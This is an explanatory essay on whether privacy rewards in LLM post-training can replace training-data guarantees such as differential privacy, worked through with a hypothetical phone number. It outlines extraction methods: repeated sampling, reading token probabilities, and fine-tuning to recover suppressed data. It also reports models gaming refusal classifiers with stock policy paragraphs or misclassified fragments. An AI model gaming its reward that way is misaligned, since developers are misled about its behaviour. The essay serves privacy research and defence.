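# Why output-level privacy rewards cannot substitute for training-data privacy guarantees

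## Memorised training data and who might recover it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text that include the names, addresses and phone numbers of real people. Models can repeat a small part of that text word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of roughly 1% for many models, which would be ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set of a trillion. The figure comes from a test that gives a model about 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether the model continues with the original text.

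A developer who wants to keep a model from revealing personal data it was trained on can target the model's answers, for instance with a privacy reward, a training score that is higher when an answer discloses no protected data. The data may still be recoverable from the model by other means. Other methods limit how much the model takes from any one record, and come with a proof. How far answers that disclose no protected data can substitute for that proof depends a good deal on who is trying to extract the data and with what tools.

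### How a phone number gets into a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens and keeps adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Post-training uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant, and can also train it to decline certain requests.

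Suppose a gardening club's newsletter lists the phone number of its treasurer, Tilda Varnham, as 555-0147. Suppose also that the model treats each digit as one token and that all seven are equally hard to guess. The probability of the full number is the product of the probabilities of its digits. A model that never saw the number in training can do little better than a one-in-ten chance on each digit, or about one in ten million for the full number. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 90%, the probability of the full number is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

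*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the surrounding text predicts a phone number, so a model can reduce its error on the number's seven tokens only by storing them. Whether it does so depends mainly on repetition, which *FictionalQA* (2025) describes as the best-supported cause of memorisation in the literature. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested this by continuing one model's training in two runs on the same data, with some new texts added to only one of them. After seeing a 256-token text once, in a batch of 128 sequences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce about 12 consecutive tokens from it. Many texts that other models seemed to have memorised after one exposure turned out to be templates or slight variants of more common text.

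How well a model memorises a text depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted invented biographies into pretraining data up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the biographies less than models trained on 100 billion. Timing also mattered. The finished model had lost biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more of those that appeared only in the last quarter than of those spread throughout.

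Larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorise it. Part of the reason may be that they have more storage capacity. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured capacity by training small models on random strings of zeros and ones, and found that it was between half a bit and one bit per parameter. A seven-digit number carries about 23 bits, so if that rate held for a model with eight billion parameters, it could store well over a hundred million phone numbers (and nothing else). The models also memorised new strings faster after training on others, and the largest one-layer models learned some new strings from one exposure. This seems at odds with the result of Huang and colleagues, though a model trained only on random strings is very different from one trained on web text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, however, found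 no consistent effect of size when they trained existing models further on sensitive records and stopped once performance on unseen text was at its best.

Rarity can also lead to memorisation, although it can look like the opposite of repetition. A record is rare in this sense when the other records do not help to predict it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed a few examples whose answer was a random four-digit number into a large set of ordinary ones. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the models memorised the numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the same few examples alone. Training continued for several more rounds because performance on the ordinary examples kept improving, and each round repeated the random numbers, which the models could learn only by memorising them.

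A model can also produce a correct answer by guessing. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that up to 90% of the four-token names that a model could be made to produce were predictable without true memorisation. The cleaner test, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls counterfactual memorisation, compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it. Varnham's number is a convenient example because a model trained without it would almost never guess it.

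### What an outsider can learn

Verbatim memorisation is exact reproduction. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by giving a model the first half of a text and checking whether it produces the second half when it always picks the most probable next token. Near-verbatim memorisation allows for small differences, counted as the edits needed to turn the output into the original. A few edits hardly matter in a newsletter article. In a phone number, a missing hyphen is harmless, but a wrong digit makes it somebody else's number. A model can also retain facts without their original wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and could still recover the personal details.

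Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text, so it gives the outsider the phone number itself. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the text an attacker can extract without access to the training data from the text a model outputs when prompted with the words that precede it in that data; the second amount is usually larger. They count a success only when at least 50 tokens match, which is a sensible guard against coincidence but would miss a phone number on its own.

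One attempt is a poor measure of the risk, because people can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore defines extraction by the chance of at least one success in a given number of tries, and shows that checking only the single most likely answer understates it. If one try succeeds with probability q, then the number of tries n needed for a chance p of success, in the form given by *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is

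n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Suppose post-training has cut the chance that a response contains Varnham's number from 48% to one in a thousand. Someone who asks once is unlikely to get the number, just as with a model that was never trained on it. But about 700 tries would give them an even chance of getting it, compared with almost seven million for the model that was never trained on it.

The outsider must also establish where an answer came from. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave an old one, apparently from a PDF online, so its answer is not evidence of memorisation. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, but they may still have memorised the number. Guo's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovene edition of an MIT Technology Review report, describes a software developer in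 Israel whose private number Gemini had given out as the help line of an unrelated payment app. Experts told Guo that training data was the most likely source in such cases, but that the exact mechanism was hard to determine.

Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The outsider already holds the record and checks whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability, typically by comparing that probability with one from a reference model. Nobody learns Varnham's number this way. Membership reveals very little when the training data is a gardening newsletter, but if it consisted of letters from an addiction clinic, membership itself would be the sensitive information.

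### Four levels of access

People with the least access can only ask the model questions and read its answers. The company's filters apply to them, and the company can log their questions and limit how many they ask.

Some services also return token probabilities, and Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who can see them. This access matters because the attacker can read the probability of a one-in-a-thousand output directly, instead of needing 700 tries to notice it.

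Further training through a service lets a customer change the model's weights without holding them. The customer submits examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer puts questions to the copy. The training may also change how readily the copy refuses requests.

Whoever holds the weights can do all of this on private hardware, with no filter, log or limit, and can also inspect the model's internal computations. A developer cannot take the weights back once others have copies. Nasr and colleagues call a model open when its weights and training data are both public, semi-open when only the weights are public, and closed when neither is.

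An attacker's position depends on prior knowledge as well as access. When Wei and colleagues supplied most of a biography and asked for the missing detail, the larger of their models, trained on the smaller corpus, was right nearly every time after just 16 copies. Accuracy dropped sharply when they supplied only the name. An old colleague of Varnham's would therefore be better placed than a stranger to recover a missing detail.

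### Suppression, removal and guarantee

Protection can act on the data, the training process or the answers. Before training, a developer can delete the newsletter, or at least its duplicates. During training, a developer can use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. A developer can also penalise memorisation directly, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do with a method they describe as an empirical defence, not a formal guarantee. To protect the answers, the survey *SoK* (2025) notes, a developer can intervene on the question, the model's internal state or the output. Privacy rewards change the model's weights, but they belong with the protections on answers because the score behind those changes depends only on sampled answers.

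Three terms describe what such measures achieve, and people often use them as if they were one.

Suppression makes protected data unlikely to appear in answers, even if the weights still contain it. A claim of suppression holds only for a particular set of prompts and sampling method, so data suppressed for polite requests in English may still appear in response to more unusual prompts.

Removing data from a model means bringing the model to the state it would have been in if it had never been trained on that data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines this using a training set D and a forget set F, the part of D to be removed. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the data, so training on D without F gives a probability distribution over possible models. Removal is exact if the procedure produces models with the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between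 the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. Researchers may measure this distance on weights or on behaviour, but the reference is always a model retrained without F.

A training-data guarantee is a proven limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, and therefore on what anyone can learn from that record through the model. It covers every record in advance, including those of people who never find out they are in the data, whereas removal applies only to records that somebody has named, usually after training. However, the guarantee permits each record a little influence, while exact removal leaves the removed records with none.

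### Three hard cases

A model that refuses every question about anyone's phone number achieves suppression but not removal, because a model retrained without the newsletter would have no special reason to refuse and might well give a wrong number. Yoon and colleagues criticise tests of forgetting on this point. Many tests score a model by how little its output overlaps with the true answer, so blanket refusal scores very well even though it moves the model away from the retrained one. Selective refusal has the further problem that if the model declines to discuss Varnham but talks freely about a made-up treasurer, an attentive user can infer that there was something to protect.

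A model can complete a passage verbatim even when its training data contained no exact copy. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch, listed the 50-token passages that they could complete verbatim, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the passages that could still be completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and some were predictable, such as counting sequences. Developers can therefore remove everything in the specified forget set and still have a model that produces the text. For example, if a club's newsletter is deleted from the data, the club's website may still list the treasurer.

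*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that even after every copy of a phone number is deleted, a model could in principle still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. The chance is one in ten million, so this is not much of a threat to Varnham. The paper's other example worries me more. A user supplies someone's address and demographics, and the model infers the person's health from what it learned about similar people. Neither deleting that person's records nor a guarantee about single records would stop the inference, because the model can make it with or without them.

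[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "Their other example" should open "Their other example is more troubling: a user supplies someone's address and demographics".]

The last case is a model that refuses by default but answers after a small change to its weights. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a simple version, a model that reports which attributes are present in an input. The model is trained to stop reporting one attribute, and the study works out when shifting the output's bias, a constant added to the score, can bring it back. Yoon and colleagues note that in language models, a little further training can reveal supposedly forgotten data, and so can quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision.

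Such a recovery is evidence that the data was never removed only if the change did not itself supply the data, as further training would if its examples contained Varnham's number. A fair comparison is to make the same change to a model retrained without the record. If the number comes back in the suppressed model but not in the retrained one, the suppressed model's weights still held it before the change. A training-data guarantee does not require this experiment for each new change, because it limits what anyone can learn from the model by any method.

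Substitution can then be tested. A privacy reward substitutes for removing a record only if an attacker with a given level of access does no better against the rewarded model than against one retrained without that record. To substitute for a guarantee, the reward would need a proven limit on what an attacker can learn about any record, even with methods nobody has tried yet. A list of failed attacks cannot prove such a limit. What would it take for training on answers alone to meet either condition, and at which levels of access?

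## What a privacy reward trains a model to do

A developer applies a privacy reward after pretraining, when the treasurer's phone number either is already in the weights or isn't. The new training changes the weights to make the sampled answers score better. Whether that removes the number depends on how scores are turned into weight changes and on what is rewarded.

Most published designs come from research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data. The test cases are mostly celebrities. Stephen King appears in a great many training documents and Tilda Varnham in one newsletter, so the results may not carry over exactly to a private person, although the training procedure would be the same.

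### How sampled answers change the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers without being shown a correct one to copy. A scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer.

Much of the recent work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the version that Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, set out, the software takes a training prompt and samples a group of answers from the current model. A scorer gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

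Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The next update makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage, Aᵢ, is positive, and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was when this training began. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

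Suppose the prompt asks for the treasurer's number and the group has eight answers. Five give the number and score 0, and the other three score 1. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the three answers that withhold the number each get an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five each get about −0.77. After the update, the model is a little less likely to give the number.

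Now suppose all eight answers give the number. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when none of the answers gives it, which matters late in training. If the number turns up in one answer in a thousand, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight will contain it, and the other groups provide no training signal about it. At that rate, a patient attacker needs only about 700 tries for an even chance of getting the number. The training signal therefore becomes very weak while the leak is still worth an attacker's time.

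The newsletter appears nowhere in this procedure. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, write out the direction in which a reward on whole answers moves the weights:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the sampled answer, yₜ its token at position t, and π the model's probability for that token given everything before it. E is an average over sampled answers. The same reward, r, multiplies every token's contribution. If the model answers "The treasurer's number is 555-0147", the harmless words get the same reward as the digits. Xu and colleagues found that the tokens carrying the fact are usually a small fraction of an answer. They argue that the reward spreads the signal over irrelevant words, and that the fact may remain in the model's probabilities after it stops appearing in answers.

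### Paying for distance from the original text

An early design, described in Kassem's *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023), aimed to make models paraphrase memorised text. It responded to a weakness of exact-match checks. In 2022, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues had built a filter that compared a model's output with the training data during generation and blocked exact copies. As Kassem recounts, they found that memorised text could still get past such a filter if the model changed its style, for instance by writing it in capital letters. The text was still easy to read even though it no longer matched the training data exactly.

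Kassem gives an example of what an exact-match check can miss. A model reproduces a sentence containing a name, a street address and a phone number, but changes one word of the address. The check does not count this as memorisation, even though the output is about 85% similar to the original and the phone number is intact.

The reward therefore measures similarity by degrees. The model receives 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and writes the next 50, and the scorer compares these with the true continuation. In the simplest version,

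reward = 100 − SacreBLEU(generated text, true text),

where SacreBLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The version that struck the best balance between dissimilarity and fluency used BERTScore, which compares the texts through another model's numerical representation of their meaning. Kassem trained three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model family, on 13,500 passages that were known to be easy to extract, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

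On 1,500 held-out passages, the average dissimilarity between the largest model's outputs and the original text rose from 27 to 62 (the model has 2.7 billion parameters). The number of outputs more than 75% similar to the original fell from 1,036 to 321. When the model received 100 extra tokens of context, which usually makes memorised text easier to extract, dissimilarity still rose, from 11 to 45. But the text became less fluent, and with too much training the model produced question marks or repeated the same word.

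During training, the model first wrote the same continuation in a different letter case. Then it changed single words and numbers, and only later did it rephrase whole passages. Each of these changes increases the measured distance from the original, and the reward depends only on that distance. If the model spelled out Varnham's number in words, anyone could still dial it, but the output would share no digits with the original, so the scorer would count no loss of privacy.

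The developer also needs the true continuation to compute the score, so the method can only train on text that somebody has already identified.

### Paying for refusal

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusal. The method first trains the model on written examples of refusals, because reinforcement learning cannot reinforce refusal in a model that never refuses. Reinforcement learning then uses questions from the forget set, which concern the person to be forgotten, and boundary questions, which have the same form but concern another well-known person. The model should keep answering the boundary questions.

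With the weights that Zhang and colleagues used, the reward has two branches:

- for a forget-set question, ½ · [the answer refuses] + ½ · [the answer names the target];
- for a boundary question, ½ · [the answer does not refuse] + ½ · [the answer overlaps enough with the original model's answer].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Whether an answer counts as a refusal depends on a list of text patterns. The highest-scoring answer to a question about Stephen King is therefore something like "I'm not familiar with Stephen King". An automated judge in the study gave that answer full marks for truthfulness, even though the original model contained a lot of information about him.

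The method works well by its own measure. Zhang and colleagues tested it on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people, which scores how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer. GRPO lowered an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on forget-set questions from 76.9 to 27.7. It also lowered the score on neighbouring facts, which the model should have kept, from 87.6 to 73.7. Written refusals alone had lowered the forget-set score only to 57.1. The reinforcement stage took 20 steps for each person, or about half an hour on four GPUs. Xu and colleagues reran the method on the same model and got reasonably close scores, 32.5 on the forget set and 71.9 on neighbouring facts.

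The average combines a larger drop on plain questions, from 70.3 to 16.8, with a smaller one on adversarial prompts, from 74.7 to 38.3. Adversarial prompts try to draw out the answer with role play, hints or a change of language, and even after the drop they expose more than twice as much of it as plain questions do.

Results on a different benchmark, about the Harry Potter books, were more striking. The score for verbatim text fell from 58.4 to 0.0 and the score for knowledge of the books fell from 63.9 to 0.9, while general usefulness did not change. Output training can therefore change a model's answers substantially, but these scores measure only the answers. The theorem that Zhang and colleagues offer in support of the method is also only about answers. It bounds how often the model refuses when it shouldn't or fails to refuse when it should.

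### Penalising forbidden terms

A developer may not want refusals at all. PURGE, the method of Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, only requires that certain terms stay out of the answer:

φ(y) = 1 if the answer y contains no term from the list F, and 0 otherwise.

To build F, the researchers ask the model questions about a person and collect its answers. GPT-4 picks out the names, titles and places that identify the person, and the researchers check its selection and keep the 50 most descriptive. This method does not require access to the original training data, but F may omit facts that the model did not happen to mention.

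In the first experiments, with the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini, recall fell modestly on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.523 to 0.422 for ordinary questions and from 0.601 to 0.481 for adversarial ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) later ran PURGE for 1,500 steps and got larger reductions, from 0.539 to 0.365 for ordinary questions and from 0.629 to 0.408 for adversarial ones. It also tried a graded reward, still computed only from the sampled text. The reward was exp(−m/τ), where m is the number of forbidden terms in the answer and τ sets how quickly the reward falls as m grows. The model can learn from a graded score even when every answer in a group leaks, because some answers can still score better than others. With this reward, training reached similar forgetting up to three times faster.

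A model trained this way often gives a wrong answer where it used to give the right one. Asked for Stephen King's first novel, it said *The Sun Also Rises* instead of *Carrie*. In that respect it is closer to removal than a refusal is. But the title of Marie Osmond's debut single, "Paper Roses", came back as "Paper Rosie". An exact check for the real title would pass that answer, and a user could guess the rest. (The example is only suggestive, since "Paper Rosie" is also the title of a real country song.)

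PURGE comes with a mathematical result that sounds like a guarantee. Under its assumptions, the probability p of a forbidden term after T updates satisfies

p_T ≤ (1 − ηε)ᵀ · p₀,

where η is the step size and ε the clipping threshold. The bound shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. More importantly, it covers the terms on the list, in answers to the kind of question used in training. It puts no limit on what someone could learn in another way. Zaradoukas and colleagues are candid about this: they write that it remains unclear whether the knowledge has gone from the model's internal representations or has only become hard to retrieve.

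### Similar scores, different behaviour

If a model can satisfy a reward in several ways, a good benchmark score may not show which one it used. Balbastre and colleagues tested this by training the same models with four different rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with ten famous people as targets and the same settings throughout.

The lexical reward was PURGE's all-or-nothing rule. The anti-refusal reward combined the same rule with a classifier that detects refusals:

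R = 0.4F + 0.6NF,

where F is 1 if no forbidden term appears and N is the classifier's confidence that the answer is not a refusal. The rubric reward relied on another language model as a judge, and gave full marks only to useful answers about the broader topic that revealed nothing specific to the target. The refusal reward simply paid for refusing.

Most runs included a short round of training on broad-topic answers before the reinforcement learning. Without it, the larger models nearly always gave the specific answer, so all the answers in a group scored alike and the algorithm had no better answer to reinforce. No 7-billion-parameter model learned from the rubric reward without this preparation.

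The researchers then asked the trained models held-out questions, and a separate judge labelled the answers. These are the median shares of answers that received each label for the 3-billion-parameter models. The labels can overlap, and "refusal or avoidance" includes changing the subject.

| Reward | Leaks meaning | Useful on the broader topic | Refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 32.5% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
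| Anti-refusal | 45.0% | 95.0% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | 1.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | 0.0% | 6.7% | 100% |

All four rewards improved the models' forgetting scores on RWKU, where lower is better. The lexical reward cut the score by 0.316, more than the refusal reward's 0.261, but the model trained with it leaked in about a third of its answers to the held-out questions. The anti-refusal reward cut the score by 0.217, and its model leaked in nearly half of its answers. Ranking the models by RWKU score alone would put them in the wrong order for privacy.

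Some models also earned reward in unintended ways. Under the anti-refusal reward, some produced stock paragraphs about AI policy that the classifier failed to flag as refusals. Under the refusal reward, some of the largest models wrote short fragments related to the target, which the classifier misclassified as refusals.

The rubric reward clearly performed best, and its result is the study's strongest evidence that a well-designed reward can suppress information without making a model useless. However, each combination had only one training run, and the test always used the most probable token at each step, which Balbastre and colleagues note can miss leaks that appear in sampled answers.

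### What the drift penalty preserves

The calculation below illustrates the effect of the drift penalty. Its figures are invented, and it does not come from any of these studies.

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. At the best possible policy, it must be impossible to gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. This requires the quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be equal for all answers y, where π₀ is the original model. Rearranged, that gives a standard result:

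π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose the original model, asked for Varnham's number, gives the true one with probability 0.30, each of 200 wrong numbers with probability 0.001, and some other kind of answer with probability 0.50. Let β be 0.1, between Zhang and colleagues' 0.01 and Kassem's 0.2. A penalty of 1 then multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, before the division by Z.

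| Answer | Original model | Every number costs 1 | Only the true number costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true number | 0.30 | 0.000027 | 0.000019 |
| Each wrong number | 0.001 | 0.00000009 | 0.0014 |
| All other answers | 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.714 |

A penalty of 1 on every number suppresses the true one well, reducing its probability to about 2.7 in 100,000. But the penalty scales every number's probability by the same factor, so the true number is still 300 times as probable as each wrong one. On the rare occasions when the model gives a number, it is the right one 60% of the time. Someone who can read the probabilities can pick out the true number because it is the most probable.

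A reward that penalises only the true number still leaves the model giving wrong ones in about 29% of its answers, and those numbers can belong to other people. It also makes the true number about 73 times less probable than each wrong one, so the true number stands out as too improbable. Among 201 candidates, 200 each have a probability of 0.14% and the true one has almost none.

In a real model the gap would be harder to spot, because millions of other numbers would have been improbable from the start. An attacker who also had the original model could find the true number by comparing the two, since it has become about 15,000 times less probable while everything else has become 43% more probable. In the ideal case, the attacker could work out the reward from the two models, up to a constant.

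Real training won't match these figures, because it stops well before the optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so β doesn't have quite the same meaning. The calculation describes the objective, which favours a model that has kept the original model's ranking of the numbers.

### The argument in premises

The case against treating a high reward as evidence of removal can now be set out in full:

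1. A privacy reward depends only on the text that the model samples in reply to training prompts.
2. Models with very different weights can produce the same text on those prompts, and so earn the same reward.
3. Some attackers use other prompts, read probabilities or change the weights, and may get different results from those models.
4. Therefore, a high reward cannot establish that an attacker would do no better than against a model retrained without the record.

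In all the designs described so far, the reward depends by design only on sampled text. The drift penalty does take account of probabilities, but it pulls the model towards a reference copy that still has the data. Besides rewarding individual tokens, Xu and colleagues add a term that spreads out the model's probabilities at the point where the fact would appear, to imitate its uncertainty about facts it never learned. Their method is therefore no longer purely a reward on outputs. With GRPO, it lowered the forget score to 22.6, from 32.5 in their RULE run. But it still works only on the questions used in training, and adversarial prompts still scored 34.0.

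The claim that different weights can earn the same reward follows almost directly from the phone-number calculation. If the model trained with a penalty of 1 for every number instead spread the same total probability evenly over all 201 numbers, its average reward would not change. The true number would then be exactly as probable as any other, whereas in the trained model it is 300 times as probable.

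The adversarial prompts in RULE's own evaluation recovered more than plain questions did, and those attackers had only text. Whether attackers could recover more by using the model's probabilities or training it further depends on the model. That possibility is enough for the argument, because a reward cannot rule out a difference it cannot detect.

A high privacy reward cannot prove whether the training data survives in the model. Critics of output training sometimes make this conclusion sound broader than it is.

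### Could the reward remove the data anyway?

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could overwrite a phone number in the process. A defender of these rewards could cite the Harry Potter scores, or the only test of recovery by further training reported for these four designs. After applying RULE, Zhang and colleagues trained the model again on the original forget passages and report that it strongly resisted relearning them. Kassem and the PURGE team report no such test, and Balbastre and colleagues state that their measurements do not rule out relearning.

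RULE's result is good evidence that the refusals withstand further training, but weaker evidence than it appears that the data was removed. That training supplied the data the model was supposed to have lost. A model retrained without those passages would presumably learn them about as easily as any other new text. If the treated model resists learning them, the more likely explanation is that its tendency to refuse survived.

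A comparison with a retrained model is more informative, and the PURGE study by Zaradoukas and colleagues includes one. It uses TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, for which researchers can train a model that never saw the forget set. One of its measures, the truth ratio, compares the probabilities a model assigns to wrong and right answers. The model trained on all the data scored 0.475, and the one trained without the forget set scored 0.627. The model treated with PURGE scored 0.484, about 6% of the way from the first score to the second. A statistical test easily distinguished the PURGE model from the retrained one. It also distinguished the models produced by every other unlearning method in the comparison, including several that use no reward, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. Still, in the only case where anyone has compared the effect of one of these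 rewards with a retrained model, the reward had suppressed much more information than it had removed.

A developer is free to weaken or drop the drift penalty. Weakening it helps against people who can only sample answers, but it doesn't change how likely the true number is relative to each wrong one. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ideal probability of the true number would be too small for anyone ever to see that number. It would still be 300 times the probability of each wrong number, because β changes only the factor that both probabilities share.

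At β = 0 the formula no longer applies. Every model that never gives a number earns the top score, and which of these models results depends on the path training takes. The objection has some merit here for a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Plain gradient steps would lower each number's score in proportion to how often the model gives that number, so the true number's score would fall fastest and the gap would narrow. But a language model's answers all share the same weights, and the easiest way to earn the reward may be to strengthen a general tendency to refuse, which could leave the stored number intact.

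Dropping the penalty also creates a risk, because Kassem included it to keep the model from producing outputs such as blank space, which is very dissimilar to any training text. The PURGE study proves that any usefulness score between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2), so the measured divergence of about 0.05 limits the loss to at most 0.16. Without a limit on the divergence, that guarantee no longer holds. The same inequality also restricts forgetting, since reducing the true number's probability from 0.30 to almost zero requires a divergence of at least about 0.18 on that question. A developer who wants the model to change a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others needs training prompts that mark the boundary between them, and the model's behaviour elsewhere then depends on how it generalises.

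If a model always gives the same refusal, its output cannot depend on Varnham's number, so an attacker who can only read text learns nothing about the number, whatever the weights contain. But it is hard to make the output constant without ruining the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced RULE's boundary questions with questions about other people to be forgotten, the score on forget-set questions fell to 19.9, but the score on facts the model should have kept also fell, from 87.6 to 23.6. With proper boundary questions, the model refuses selectively, which reveals who is on the list, and RULE also rewards the model for naming the person it declines to discuss.

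A model that has stored the number and one that never saw it can both have the same refusal as their most probable answer, while assigning different probabilities to less likely answers. In the worked example, the refusing model gives no number in more than 99.99% of its answers, but its probabilities still reveal the correct number.

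## What differential privacy guarantees about training data

Differential privacy compares two training runs whose data is the same except that one includes a gardening club's newsletter and the other doesn't. If both runs are almost equally likely to produce any given model, nobody can learn much about the newsletter from the model, whatever they ask it or do to its weights.

### Two datasets that differ in one record

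The idea is older than large language models. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), considered a server that holds a sensitive database and answers statistical questions about it. They required that changing one entry should change the probability of any series of answers by no more than a small factor. In the same year, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), added an allowance for rare exceptions, which gives the definition that researchers now use. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

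Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a language model, M is the training procedure and the result is the trained weights. Either dataset can be D, so the limit applies in both directions.

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At an epsilon of 2, no result can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable with the newsletter as without it, apart from the allowance δ. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is about 1.1. If epsilon and δ were both zero, neither the newsletter nor any other record would make a difference. One could then replace the whole dataset a record at a time without changing the probability of any result, so the model would have learned nothing from the data. A useful model therefore has to leak a little about its data, and epsilon limits how much.

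The inequality has no term for the attacker, so the limit applies even to someone who knows the training method, holds the weights and controls all the training data except the one record. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016), which introduced the standard way of training neural networks under this definition, allows for such an attacker.

### How private training works

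In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to predict those examples better. An unusual example, such as a random phone number, can have a very large gradient and so change the weights a lot to fit that one example.

The method of Abadi and colleagues, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes this procedure in a few places. At each step, every record has the same small chance of entering the batch, independently of the others. The software computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and measures its length ‖g‖. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, the software shrinks the gradient to that limit:

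clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C).

It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.

With a batch of 1,000 records, C = 1 and σ = 4, the newsletter can move the average gradient by at most 0.001, however surprising its contents. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.004, so it hides the newsletter's contribution. If all 1,000 records have gradients of length 0.5 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.5, which is 125 times the noise. The model can therefore still learn patterns that almost every record shares, such as grammar.

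Abadi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training normally and adding noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a good estimate of how far one record can move the weights over a whole training run. The noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

Every step still reveals a little, so the developer has to keep a running total of the privacy loss. The simplest rule, proved in Dwork and Kenthapadi's paper, is that T steps together have at most T times the epsilon and T times the delta of one step. Over thousands of steps, this greatly overstates the loss. Abadi and colleagues therefore developed a tighter calculation, the moments accountant, which uses the type of noise and the random choice of records. For 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, it gives an epsilon of about 1.26. The best general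 theorem before it gave 9.34 for the same training. The model is equally private under either calculation, so epsilon is an upper bound on what leaks, and the true amount may be much lower.

### What the numbers rule out

A membership test takes a model and a record, and answers yes or no. Let S be all the models for which the test says yes about the newsletter. If the newsletter was in the data, a yes is correct; otherwise it is a false positive. The definition then gives

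share of members found ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

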